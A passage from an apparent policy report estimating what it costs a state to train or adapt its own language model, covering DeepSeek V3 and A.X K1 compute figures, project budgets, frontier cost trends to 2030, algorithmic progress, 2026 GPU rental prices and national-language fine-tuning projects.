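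The same paper reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the reported pre-training figure. The assumed speed therefore accounts for a factor of 2.9 out of the 3.7. The rest comes from two smaller differences. The measured speed implies that the run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than the study's 3 × 10²⁴, and the study leaves out the stages after pre-training.

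The hardware looks much less affordable when the bill is recalculated with DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. The A100 rows in the last column assume that A100s also reach 39 percent of their 16-bit rating, which is probably too high because they cannot train with 8-bit numbers.

| Scenario | Study's total | Study's formula, before duty | DeepSeek's actual GPU-hours, before duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
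| H100, 90 days | $13.9 million | $15.0 million | $55 million |
| H100, 150 days | $8.4 million | $9.0 million | $33 million |
| A100, 90 days | $32.6 million | $35.0 million | $64 million |
| A100, 150 days | $19.7 million | $21.0 million | $38 million |

The 90-day H100 scenario now exceeds the $52 million ceiling even in Mexico, and Brazil's duty would raise its cost to about $64 million. It would also need 1.5 megawatts at the power draw per chip implied by the study's totals. The 150-day version still passes, at $33 million in Mexico and $39 million in Brazil, and draws a little over 0.9 megawatts. The study's advice to train for longer therefore remains sound, and following it matters more than the study estimated. Its claim that chip generation is the deciding factor is weaker. The A100's cost disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 15 percent, because most of it came from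 comparing one chip's 8-bit rating with the other's 16-bit rating.

The study also errs in the other direction by charging the full price of the cluster to one model, although the government would still own the chips after 150 days. At the study's price of $42,900 per installed H100, buying becomes cheaper than renting at $2 an hour only after about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of continuous use. A state with no other work for the chips should therefore rent. Renting DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 to $4 would cost $5.6 million to $11.2 million. The study's headline estimate of $8 million to $14 million is close to the price of a rented final run mostly because its two errors offset each other.

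### What happened in a real national run

South Korea's A.X K1 is a useful test because SK Telecom planned it with the same kind of formula. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the team had 1,024 H200 chips for about 75 days. Assuming 384 trillion operations per second per chip, an estimate based on DeepSeek's results, it calculated that it could use 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used published scaling laws, which relate a model's size and the amount of training text to its quality, to choose a model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token.

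In the first configuration, the chips ran at 95 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the assumed speed. At that rate, the planned work would have taken 7.4 million GPU-hours. The engineers then changed how they split the model across chips, which raised the speed to 261 trillion. Switching to 8-bit numbers brought it to 289 trillion, and a more efficient calculation of the prediction error brought it to 302 trillion. At that speed, the same work takes about 2.3 million GPU-hours. Even at $2 an hour, the engineers' changes cut the cost by about $10 million.

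The network was part of the trouble. DeepSeek's method for splitting a model across many chips depends on low-level control of fast network hardware, and SK Telecom notes that network speed in managed clouds varies with the equipment and its settings. A small state that rents its chips could easily have the same problem.

Tuning did not close the whole gap, so SK Telecom added 512 chips to its original 1,024 "after several days" and finished pre-training in about 73 days. Using 1,024 chips for all 73 days would have taken 1.8 million GPU-hours, and using 1,536 would have taken 2.7 million. The extra chips arrived early, so the total was probably about 2.6 million. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, that is $5 million to $10 million.

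The whole project took about four months, but a first-time team should not plan on the same schedule. SK Telecom prepared the data with tools it had already built, including earlier language models, a Korean text classifier, and a vision model for reading PDF files.

### What comes on top of the final run

Trial runs are probably the largest extra cost. A team has to test its tokenizer, data mixture, settings and software on smaller models before risking millions of dollars on a big one. Some runs fail, and chips can sit idle while engineers look for the fault.

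Estimates differ on how much computing development requires beyond the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Denain and Wu found far higher ratios when they compared companies' total research computing with the final runs of their released models. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax, which correspond to multipliers of about 10, 8 and 4. MiniMax's multiplier may be too low for language models, because a video model accounts for roughly 40 percent of the company's estimated training spending.

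A government building one model should need less than these companies, whose totals include basic research, unreleased models and work towards the next generation. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, advise governments to follow proven designs. MiniMax's lower ratio fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas save much, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

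The Korean run suggests that borrowing a design helps but doesn't remove the need to test. SK Telecom took most of its design from published work but still trained a 20-billion-parameter version first as a rehearsal. It tried a less compute-intensive form of attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other, and dropped it as unreliable. It also tested and rejected a newer training algorithm that slowed training in the company's software. For a first national project, a total cost of 2 to 4 times that of the final run seems realistic. The lower multiplier of 1.2 fits a team whose setup already works.

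Staff costs are harder to estimate. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, computing costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Salaries probably take up a larger share of a small national project's budget, because a team needs people for data, software, training, testing and safety whether it rents 1,000 chips or 10,000. Money alone may not be enough. Lu and colleagues write that the software for the largest runs cannot be bought off the shelf, that very few people have the experience to build it, and that losing one lead architect can delay a project by months or even years.

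Lu and colleagues also suggest using the market value of companies that have built models of the desired quality as an order-of-magnitude guide to the budget. This seems likely to mislead a ministry, because a company's value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a public project has no such profits. The guide is useful mainly as a warning that a good team costs more than its chip time.

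Data can be cheap or very expensive. SK Telecom used about 10 trillion tokens for pre-training, including text from PDF files and Korean web pages rewritten by its own smaller model. It used open models to write some of its 7.5 million post-training examples, about 2.7 million of which were in Korean. Machine-written text reduces costs, but Singapore's team found that people still had to check it. The team also had to send interviewers into the field to ask about topics the web barely covers, such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers. Copyright holders raised their prices after the first big lawsuits against AI companies.

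Further training adds to the cost. DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training cost about $10,000, but that was before most developers taught their models to reason at length. MiniMax spent about $0.53 million (258,000 GPU-hours) on reinforcement learning for its M1 reasoning model, a stage that rewards the model for good answers. Before that, it had continued pre-training on another 7.5 trillion tokens, compared with 11.4 trillion for the original model. An update of that kind can cost more than half as much as the first run.

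### A budget for a complete first project

The budget below is for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale Malagon and colleagues chose. It covers two years up to the release and one year of further training. The low case assumes 35 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the middle case 25 percent and $3, and the high case 15 percent and $4. The final run takes 2.4 million GPU-hours in the low case, 3.4 million in the middle case and 5.6 million in the high case.

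| Item | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | $5 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| Trial and failed runs (1, 2 or 3 times the final run) | $5 million | $20 million | $67 million |
| Staff for two years | $6 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Data and tests | $2 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Further training in the first year after release | $1 million | $5 million | $22 million |
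| Total, rounded | $20 million | $55 million | $155 million |

The staff row assumes 40 people at a full cost of $80,000 a year each in the low case, 70 people at $110,000 in the middle case, and 100 people at $150,000 in the high case. A poorer country could pay less for most of the team, but not for the few engineers who have run large training jobs, since foreign companies would hire them too. The data row is the weakest estimate, a guess based on what the Korean, Swiss and Singaporean teams describe doing, and it assumes the state mostly uses free text. The last row ranges from a quarter of the final run to a full repeat.

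The middle column is the best guide for a beginner, because the high case assumes that everything goes wrong at once and the low case assumes an experienced team. The middle total is close to the $52 million that Singapore disclosed for the whole SEA-LION family. None of the columns includes hosting.

A state can cut this budget substantially by training a smaller model or using a machine it already owns. Olmo 3.1 needed about 1.4 million GPU-hours, which its developers price at about $2.75 million. Training a model on that scale would cut computing costs by more than half but barely change staff and data costs. Using a state-owned machine, as Switzerland did, removes most of the computing from the cash budget.

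Buying chips for this one project would cost much more than renting them. Finishing the middle case's final run in 90 days takes about 1,560 chips, which would cost $67 million before duty at the study's prices. Renting all the compute in the middle column costs about $35 million.

### How far behind the frontier such a model would be

A.X K1 is probably the best evidence here, because SK Telecom compared it with two strong open-weight models of the same kind, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, which had come out in China two to four months earlier. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, A.X K1 scored 89.8 on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 88.4 and 86.0 for the other two. It was far worse with long documents, scoring 36.0 against 53.3 and 54.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 8.6 and the others about 13. SK Telecom attributes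 the lower scores to its smaller budget for computing and training text, which is plausible.

The Korean results are more awkward, since Korean was a large part of the reason to build the model. With reasoning on, A.X K1 was narrowly ahead on KMMLU, a broad Korean knowledge test, but more than ten points behind on KoBALT, another Korean test. With reasoning off, it scored below both Chinese models on all four Korean knowledge tests that SK Telecom reports. Training a model from scratch doesn't guarantee that it will be better in the national language than a larger foreign one.

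The open-weight models in that comparison also trail the closed frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills, though the gap may differ for other skills. An experienced company that roughly matches recent open models in some areas and trails them in others is therefore probably around a year behind the frontier at release. A first-time national team, which has less practice and must settle its design early, is more likely to be one to two years behind.

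More money would narrow this gap only slowly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The middle-case budget would cover less than ten hours of that spending. A state that starts in early 2027, takes two years and trails by the estimated lag will release a model in early 2029 that is about as capable as the best closed models of 2027 or early 2028.

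## How will training costs change by 2030?

Each year it costs more to train one of the most capable models, but less to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If published trends continue, a frontier training run will cost about 33 times as much at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and reaching a fixed level of ability will take about 1/64 as much compute over the same period. Neither trend is likely to hold exactly.

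A complete first project at DeepSeek V3's level, which would cost a state about $55 million today, will probably cost $20 million to $30 million by the end of 2030, mostly for staff and data. But a state that keeps its budget flat will fall further behind the frontier each year.

### The cost of matching the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. The estimates include electricity and the value the chips lose during the run. A new chip loses about 28 percent of its value in a year because better ones appear, so a $30,000 chip adds roughly $1.10 an hour to the cost of the run, excluding servers and networking. The cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since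 2016 (90 percent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives almost the same growth rate, but the costs are about twice as high.

The most expensive run in the paper's data was GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold each year, it will reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027 and about $33 billion at the end of 2030 (2.4⁴ ≈ 33). The confidence interval for the growth rate alone puts the four-year multiplier anywhere from 16 to 71.

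Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) dates that rate from 2020, so it leaves out the slower early years. The rate also depends on which models are counted. In Cottier and colleagues' data, it rises to about 3 without Google's models, whose chip costs they had to estimate. The faster rate is consistent with two other figures on the dashboard. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, so costs should grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, a year. At 3.5 times a year, costs grow 150-fold in four years, and the $1 billion run would cost $150 billion.

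The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs would cost about $900 million. The method that puts GPT-4 at $40 million would give perhaps $450 million, which falls between the slower trend's prediction for that date, about $300 million, and the faster trend's, about $730 million. One model is weak evidence, and companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

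The 150-fold figure is hard to believe given what the hardware would cost. The chips, servers and networks behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the charge for the run itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Training costs grew faster, partly because developers now keep a machine on one run for longer. Even at the slower rate, the cost of a leading machine would rise from $800 million in early 2023 to about $120 billion at the end of 2030. At Cottier and colleagues' own growth rate for hardware purchases, 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $1 trillion. For comparison, the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* total about $196 billion for all the AI chips it tracks in 2025.

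Power and chip factories also limit growth in training compute. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, and Epoch AI finds that building one takes about two years. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow around 2029, because investors or chip factories would reach their limits. It guessed that AI chips already took about 15 percent of factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs many more factories.

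If training costs rise by a factor of 2.4 a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5 a year after that, a frontier run will cost about $13 billion at the end of 2030. That is nearly four times South Korea's whole request for its frontier programme, so even with this slowdown, no small or middle-income state could afford a frontier run.

### The cost of a fixed level of ability

The usual source for the falling cost is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of English text. Then they fitted a formula for the prediction error:

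error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

They estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the data. The effective numbers of parameters and tokens start at the real numbers, and both grow by a fixed percentage per year of publication, so better methods have the same effect in the formula as more parameters and text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

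If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in four years. The confidence interval puts that factor between 11 and nearly 800. At the central estimate, the compute needed to match DeepSeek V3 would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4.7 × 10²² by the end of 2030, close to what Singapore used for the largest of its first SEA-LION models.

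Ho and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. Their data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, while developers have since put much more effort into post-training and reasoning. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later accepted another criticism, that the 2024 method assumes every developer had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

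Experiments give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and swapped one ingredient at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Because the savings overlapped, together they reduced compute 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if each had kept its full effect. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest quality target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to about 350-fold at the compute levels of 2023.

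The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing parameters against training text together account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain that experiments can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This matters a lot for forecasts, because a national team that starts in 2027 will already have both and can't gain from them again. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further.

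Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better text saved a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Together they saved a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, far less than the 44 that multiplying the separate savings would give. Patel and Han expect larger gains at larger scales, but note that most of their datasets are successively better selections from the same web crawl, so this source of progress could run out.

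An online contest gives nearly the same rate. Entrants race to train a model of about GPT-2's size to a fixed score on eight H100s, with the data held constant. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up to the work by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.2 after a rough adjustment for better data. Some of the winning techniques probably work only for models of that size.

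Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and the cost of his own replication in January 2026 at about $73. On these figures, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, which already includes the effect of cheaper chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher when they cover recent models and include post-training. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks. From 2023 to 2025, this compute fell 16-fold per year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average. One commenter objected that the method produces extreme results for individual score levels, such as a yearly fall of more than 19,000-fold, and that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. The post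 forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025, better data and recipes | 1.57× | 6× |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | GPT-2-sized models, same data | 1.6× | 7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated from small models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 19× |
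| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023, pre-training | 2.8× | 64× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10,000× |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 65,000× or more |

The declines in the last two rows can't continue for four years, because a 65,000-fold fall would let one H100 train a model of DeepSeek V3's ability in about two days. They may hold for the next year or so, because later developers can train on text that a stronger model has written, a method called distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied for about 3 percent of the training compute. A state that wants the fastest fall in cost therefore has to rely on other developers' models, which weakens the main reason for training from scratch. Part of the recent gain also comes from models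 that reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to hosting.

For planning, 1.6 times a year is a sensible low rate and 2.8 a central one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the eight-month halving, but their example is more cautious. In it, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 costs single-digit millions in 2026. That is about a tenfold fall in three years, or 2.2 times a year, including the effect of cheaper chips.

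### Why chip rents went up in 2026

Better methods reduce the GPU-hours a state needs, but the cost also depends on the price of each hour, which was falling until late 2025. In the survey behind SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Most people in the market expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

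The trend in H100 rental prices then reversed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the typical one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40 percent in five months. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps arrange some rentals, so it has an interest in an active market, but later figures from elsewhere also show higher prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 by mid-October 2026.

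Demand was the main cause. Software agents that work through long tasks, often many at once, use far more tokens than a chatbot. Image and video generation grew quickly, and so did the use of open-weight models, which many companies run on rented chips. AI developers with new funding renewed their contracts on old H100s, so those chips did not return to the market.

Rising memory prices also limited the supply of computing capacity. By early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. By March, SemiAnalysis found that all the capacity due online before August or September already had a buyer.

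The published prices for an H100 now differ by more than a dollar:

| Measure | Date (2026) | Price per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed rentals at smaller cloud companies (EconoTimes) | mid-October | $2.74 |
| Composite of listed prices and contracts (SemiAnalysis) | mid-November | $2.82 |
| Advertised, reserved in advance (Sarı) | early November | $3.26 |
| Advertised, on demand (EconoTimes) | mid-October | $3.53 |
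| Advertised, on demand (Sarı) | early November | $3.92 |

Advertised prices are higher because they cover short rentals with no commitment, and because large buyers negotiate. They also lag the market, since a cloud company typically leaves its on-demand price unchanged for months while the share of its chips in use rises and falls. The composite index gives the largest cloud companies extra weight, so it missed the whole jump in contract prices, standing at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. By March, on-demand H100s had sold out and nobody could rent one at the listed price. Contract and transaction prices are the better guide for a state that needs a thousand chips for months.

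The $1.60 median cited earlier is a poor guide to the H100's hourly price, because Sarı groups the H100 with much weaker chips such as the T4. The low-case budget's $2 an hour therefore looks out of date, while the middle case's $3 is about right.

Rental prices have risen faster for newer chips. The median advertised price of the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of that rise may come from more expensive models joining the listings. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for November 28 of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. An H200 is no faster at arithmetic than an H100 but has more memory, which helps most in serving large models to users. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the computing speed that costs $2.95 on an H100 costs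 about $4 on a B200. A state that only wants to train models would probably do better renting H100s, if it can find enough of them.

Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, and half had none available. Large providers prefer to rent for a year or more and usually require about 25 percent in advance. A one-year contract for the 1,560 chips in the middle-case budget would cost about $41 million at $3 per chip-hour, with about $10 million due at the start. The middle case uses about $35 million of compute in total, so the contract would waste little, but only if the team kept the chips busy from the first month, which a new team probably couldn't do.

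### Three price paths to 2030

All three paths start at $3 per H100-hour and end in December 2030. A state may well be using other chips by then, so the price is for the amount of computing an H100 does in an hour.

On the falling path, rents follow the long-run trend in purchase prices. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Four years at that rate would make computing 4.9 times cheaper, cutting the $3 hour to about $0.61. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The trend also measures what chips cost their owners, not rents. In 2026 owners' costs per unit of computing kept falling in theory, but rents rose because scarcity let sellers keep the difference.

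The flat path keeps the price at $3. It would fit a market in which chips improve but demand absorbs the gain.

The price doubles to $6 on the scarce path, rising about 19 percent a year. That is much slower than the rise since October 2025, but the increase would have to continue for four years while supply grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and data centres ordered during the 2026 shortage should open around 2028. A price between $1 and $3 therefore seems most likely for 2030, with $6 possible if the use of agents keeps growing faster than supply.

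The table applies each path to the middle-case budget of $55 million for a model as capable as DeepSeek V3. Compute makes up $35 million of that, including about $10 million for the final run, and this amount changes with the price of compute and with better methods. The table holds the other $20 million, for staff and data, constant.

| Price path | Price per hour | Final run, methods improve 1.6× a year | Whole project | Final run, methods improve 2.8× a year | Whole project |
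| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | $0.61 | $0.3 million | $21 million | $0.03 million | $20 million |
| Flat | $3 | $1.5 million | $25 million | $0.2 million | $21 million |
| Scarce | $6 | $3.1 million | $31 million | $0.3 million | $21 million |

Chip prices matter much less than the news from 2026 suggests. Even on the scarce path with slow progress, the project costs $31 million, little more than half of today's figure. Prices determine the outcome only if methods stop improving, in which case the project would cost $27 million on the falling path, $55 million on the flat one and $90 million on the scarce one.

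Staff and data costs are the least certain part of this calculation. The same $20 million may buy less in 2030 if foreign companies keep bidding up experienced engineers' pay, or more if AI tools take over much of the programming and data cleaning.

### What a constant budget buys

The model in that table would be as capable as one DeepSeek released in December 2024, and few people may want to use it by 2030. A more practical question for a ministry is how far behind the frontier its model would be on a given budget.

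Suppose a state can spend $10 million on a final training run while a frontier run costs $1 billion, 100 times as much. A frontier model from one year earlier cost 2.4 times less to train when it was new, and better methods (2.8 times) and cheaper chips (1.49 times) have since made it about 4.2 times cheaper to reproduce. Each year of delay therefore cuts the cost by a factor of about 10 (2.4 × 4.2), and two years cut it by about 100. By this estimate, $10 million buys a model about two years behind the frontier, at the far end of the one to two years given above for a first national team.

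By the end of 2030 the frontier run costs $33 billion on the same trend, 3,300 times the state's budget, and the lag has grown to about three and a half years. The result depends on how fast the cost of a fixed ability falls:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability | Lag at the start of 2027 | Lag at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5×, as in the GPT-2 record | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
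| 4.2×, eight-month halving plus cheaper chips | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 20×, the forecast from recent catch-up | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

In the middle row, the state would have to raise its spending on a final run as fast as the leading companies do to stay two years behind them, from $10 million now to about $330 million at the end of 2030. In all three rows, a state with a constant budget would fall further behind.

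A slowdown at the frontier would help smaller states less than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the largest efficiency gains appear only as developers use more compute, so limits on power, chips or capital could also slow the improvement in methods. If the frontier run costs $13 billion in 2030 and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the $10 million model would be about four and a half years behind, the same as without the slowdown. It would match a frontier model from mid-2026, before the slowdown began.

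## What does it cost to adapt an open model instead?

The computing needed to adapt an open-weight model to one national language usually costs between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars. Including staff, data, tests and failed attempts, a first project probably costs about $4 million, compared with the $55 million estimated earlier for training from scratch. The adapted model usually writes the local language much better than the original, but it learns few new facts about the country. A newer general model may also outperform it within a year or two, so the state has to keep repeating the work.

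### The methods, from cheapest to most expensive

Instruction tuning needs only questions paired with good answers. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) used 766,000 such pairs to adapt two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, to Estonian. About 46,000 pairs came from a public service where linguists answer questions about Estonian usage, and most of the others were in English. This stage took 240 GPU-hours. Tuning the model to people's ratings of answers took another 26, using English ratings because no Estonian ones existed. These figures count each half of an AMD MI250X card as one GPU, and half a card has about a fifth of an H100's rated speed, so they overstate the cost.

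Low-rank fine-tuning makes instruction tuning cheaper still. A model stores most of its parameters in large square tables, and ordinary tuning adjusts every entry. The low-rank method freezes each table W and learns a small correction instead:

new table = W + B × A

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1 percent as many. This saves memory more than time, because the chips must still run every token through the whole model. A ministry can tune a fairly large model this way on a handful of chips. The method suits narrow jobs such as sorting letters or drafting standard replies.

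Both methods mostly change how a model answers. If it handles a language badly, developers need to continue pre-training it on billions of tokens of new text. The Estonian run on Llama processed 47.9 billion tokens and took 10,592 GPU-hours, 44 times as many as the instruction tuning. Only about a fifth of the text was Estonian. The rest was English, computer code, mathematics and instruction examples, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose its old abilities. A version that Dorkin and colleagues trained on Estonian text alone averaged 64.1 on Estonian tests, against 69.5 for the mixed-text version, and scored eight points lower in English. Training on the Estonian text a second and third time added less than one point, so a small language community gains more from finding new text than from buying more chip time.

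Developers can improve an adapted model at almost no cost by reusing Meta's tuning. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 as both a base model and a tuned chat model, and subtracting the base model's parameters from the chat model's leaves the changes that made it a good assistant. The Estonian team added half of that difference to its own model, and the average score on Estonian tests rose from 57.6 to 63.9, compared with 51.0 for Meta's chat model. In English, the Estonian model scored 66.5, slightly below the 68.8 for Meta's model.

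The most elaborate method also extends the vocabulary, so that the model reads the language in fewer, longer tokens. Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, did this for eight Indian languages on an open Nvidia model. They added 32,000 tokens to the original 131,072 and set each new token's starting parameters to the average of those for the pieces it replaced. They then trained only the new parameters, on about 3 billion tokens, and after that the whole model, on 1.27 trillion. Tokens per word fell from 3.55 to 2.18. The score on MILU, a knowledge test in Indian languages, rose from 40.6 to 53.5, while the score on MMLU, a similar English test, fell from 78.5 to 75.1. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder English test, fell by more than nine points.

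The work is also easy to get wrong. In an early run, a routine setting in the training software slowly changed parameters that the engineers thought they had frozen. English scores fell almost to random guessing, while the usual progress measure looked normal. A first-time team that watched only that measure could waste weeks of chip time.

New tokens may not improve quality. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) found that, on both models tested, continued pre-training on Nepali text gave the best predictions of unseen Nepali text when no tokens were added. On one model, the best extension did shrink the training text from 417 million tokens to 286 million. Fewer tokens should make a model cheaper to host, but neither team demonstrated faster answers of equal quality. Benki and colleagues also did not run a comparison with the old vocabulary, so their gains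 may come entirely from the extra training.

### What the chip time costs

The table is based on $3 per hour of H100-class computing, the middle figure used so far. The Estonian row converts the AMD hours to H100-hours at 25 percent utilisation, almost exactly the rate the Indian team reports for its own run.

| Project | Base model | Text processed | GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
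| Thai model from the Mangosteen corpus | — | — | 2,000 | $6,000 |
| EstLLM, Estonia | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 47.9 billion tokens | about 2,600 | $8,000 |
| Benki and colleagues, India | Nemotron 3 Nano, 32 billion (3.3 billion active) | 1.27 trillion tokens | about 35,000 | $105,000 |
| SEA-LION version 3, Singapore | Llama, 70 billion | 200 billion tokens | about 76,000 | $230,000 |

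The Indian team's run would cost about $240,000 at the late-November rental price of $6.88 for an H200, the chip it used. The team's base model activates only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it processed six times as much text as Singapore did in less than half the GPU-hours. The choice of base model can affect the cost more than the amount of text does.

Some projects are even smaller. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 with four H100s, and *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) used 80 H200s to adapt models from Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba to Hebrew. Very small budgets leave no room for error, however. *Mangosteen* (2025) had 2,000 GPU-hours, enough for only one full trial.

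A government would probably want something larger than 8 billion parameters. Suppose it picks a 30-billion-parameter model in which every parameter is active, and has 25 billion tokens of clean text in its language. That is about three times what the Estonian team had and less than half of the 64 billion tokens behind ThaiLLM, a Thai project. If local text makes up a quarter of the mixture, the run processes 100 billion tokens:

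6 × 30 billion × 100 billion = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

At 25 percent utilisation, this takes about 20,000 H100-hours, or 13 days on 64 chips, and costs about $60,000. Instruction tuning adds a few thousand dollars at most. Experiments cost far more than either. The Estonian team used about 100,000 of its GPU-hours in all, more than nine times as many as the Llama run, partly because it also adapted Apertus. At the same ratio, chips would cost about $600,000 in total.

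Most of the budget goes to people. Fifteen staff at $110,000 a year for 18 months cost $2.5 million, and $1 million for data and tests seems reasonable for a language with few existing tests, which brings the total to about $4 million. The staff and data figures are guesses, and a plausible range is $2 million to $8 million. Taiwan's TAIDE is the only national project that only adapted models and disclosed its budget. Its $7.4 million is near the top of that range and covered more than one model. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, said it trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000 (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). A whole project therefore costs roughly single-digit millions of dollars, and the training run alone costs far less.

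Chip prices will hardly affect this budget by 2030. Even if rents double, the project costs $600,000 more.

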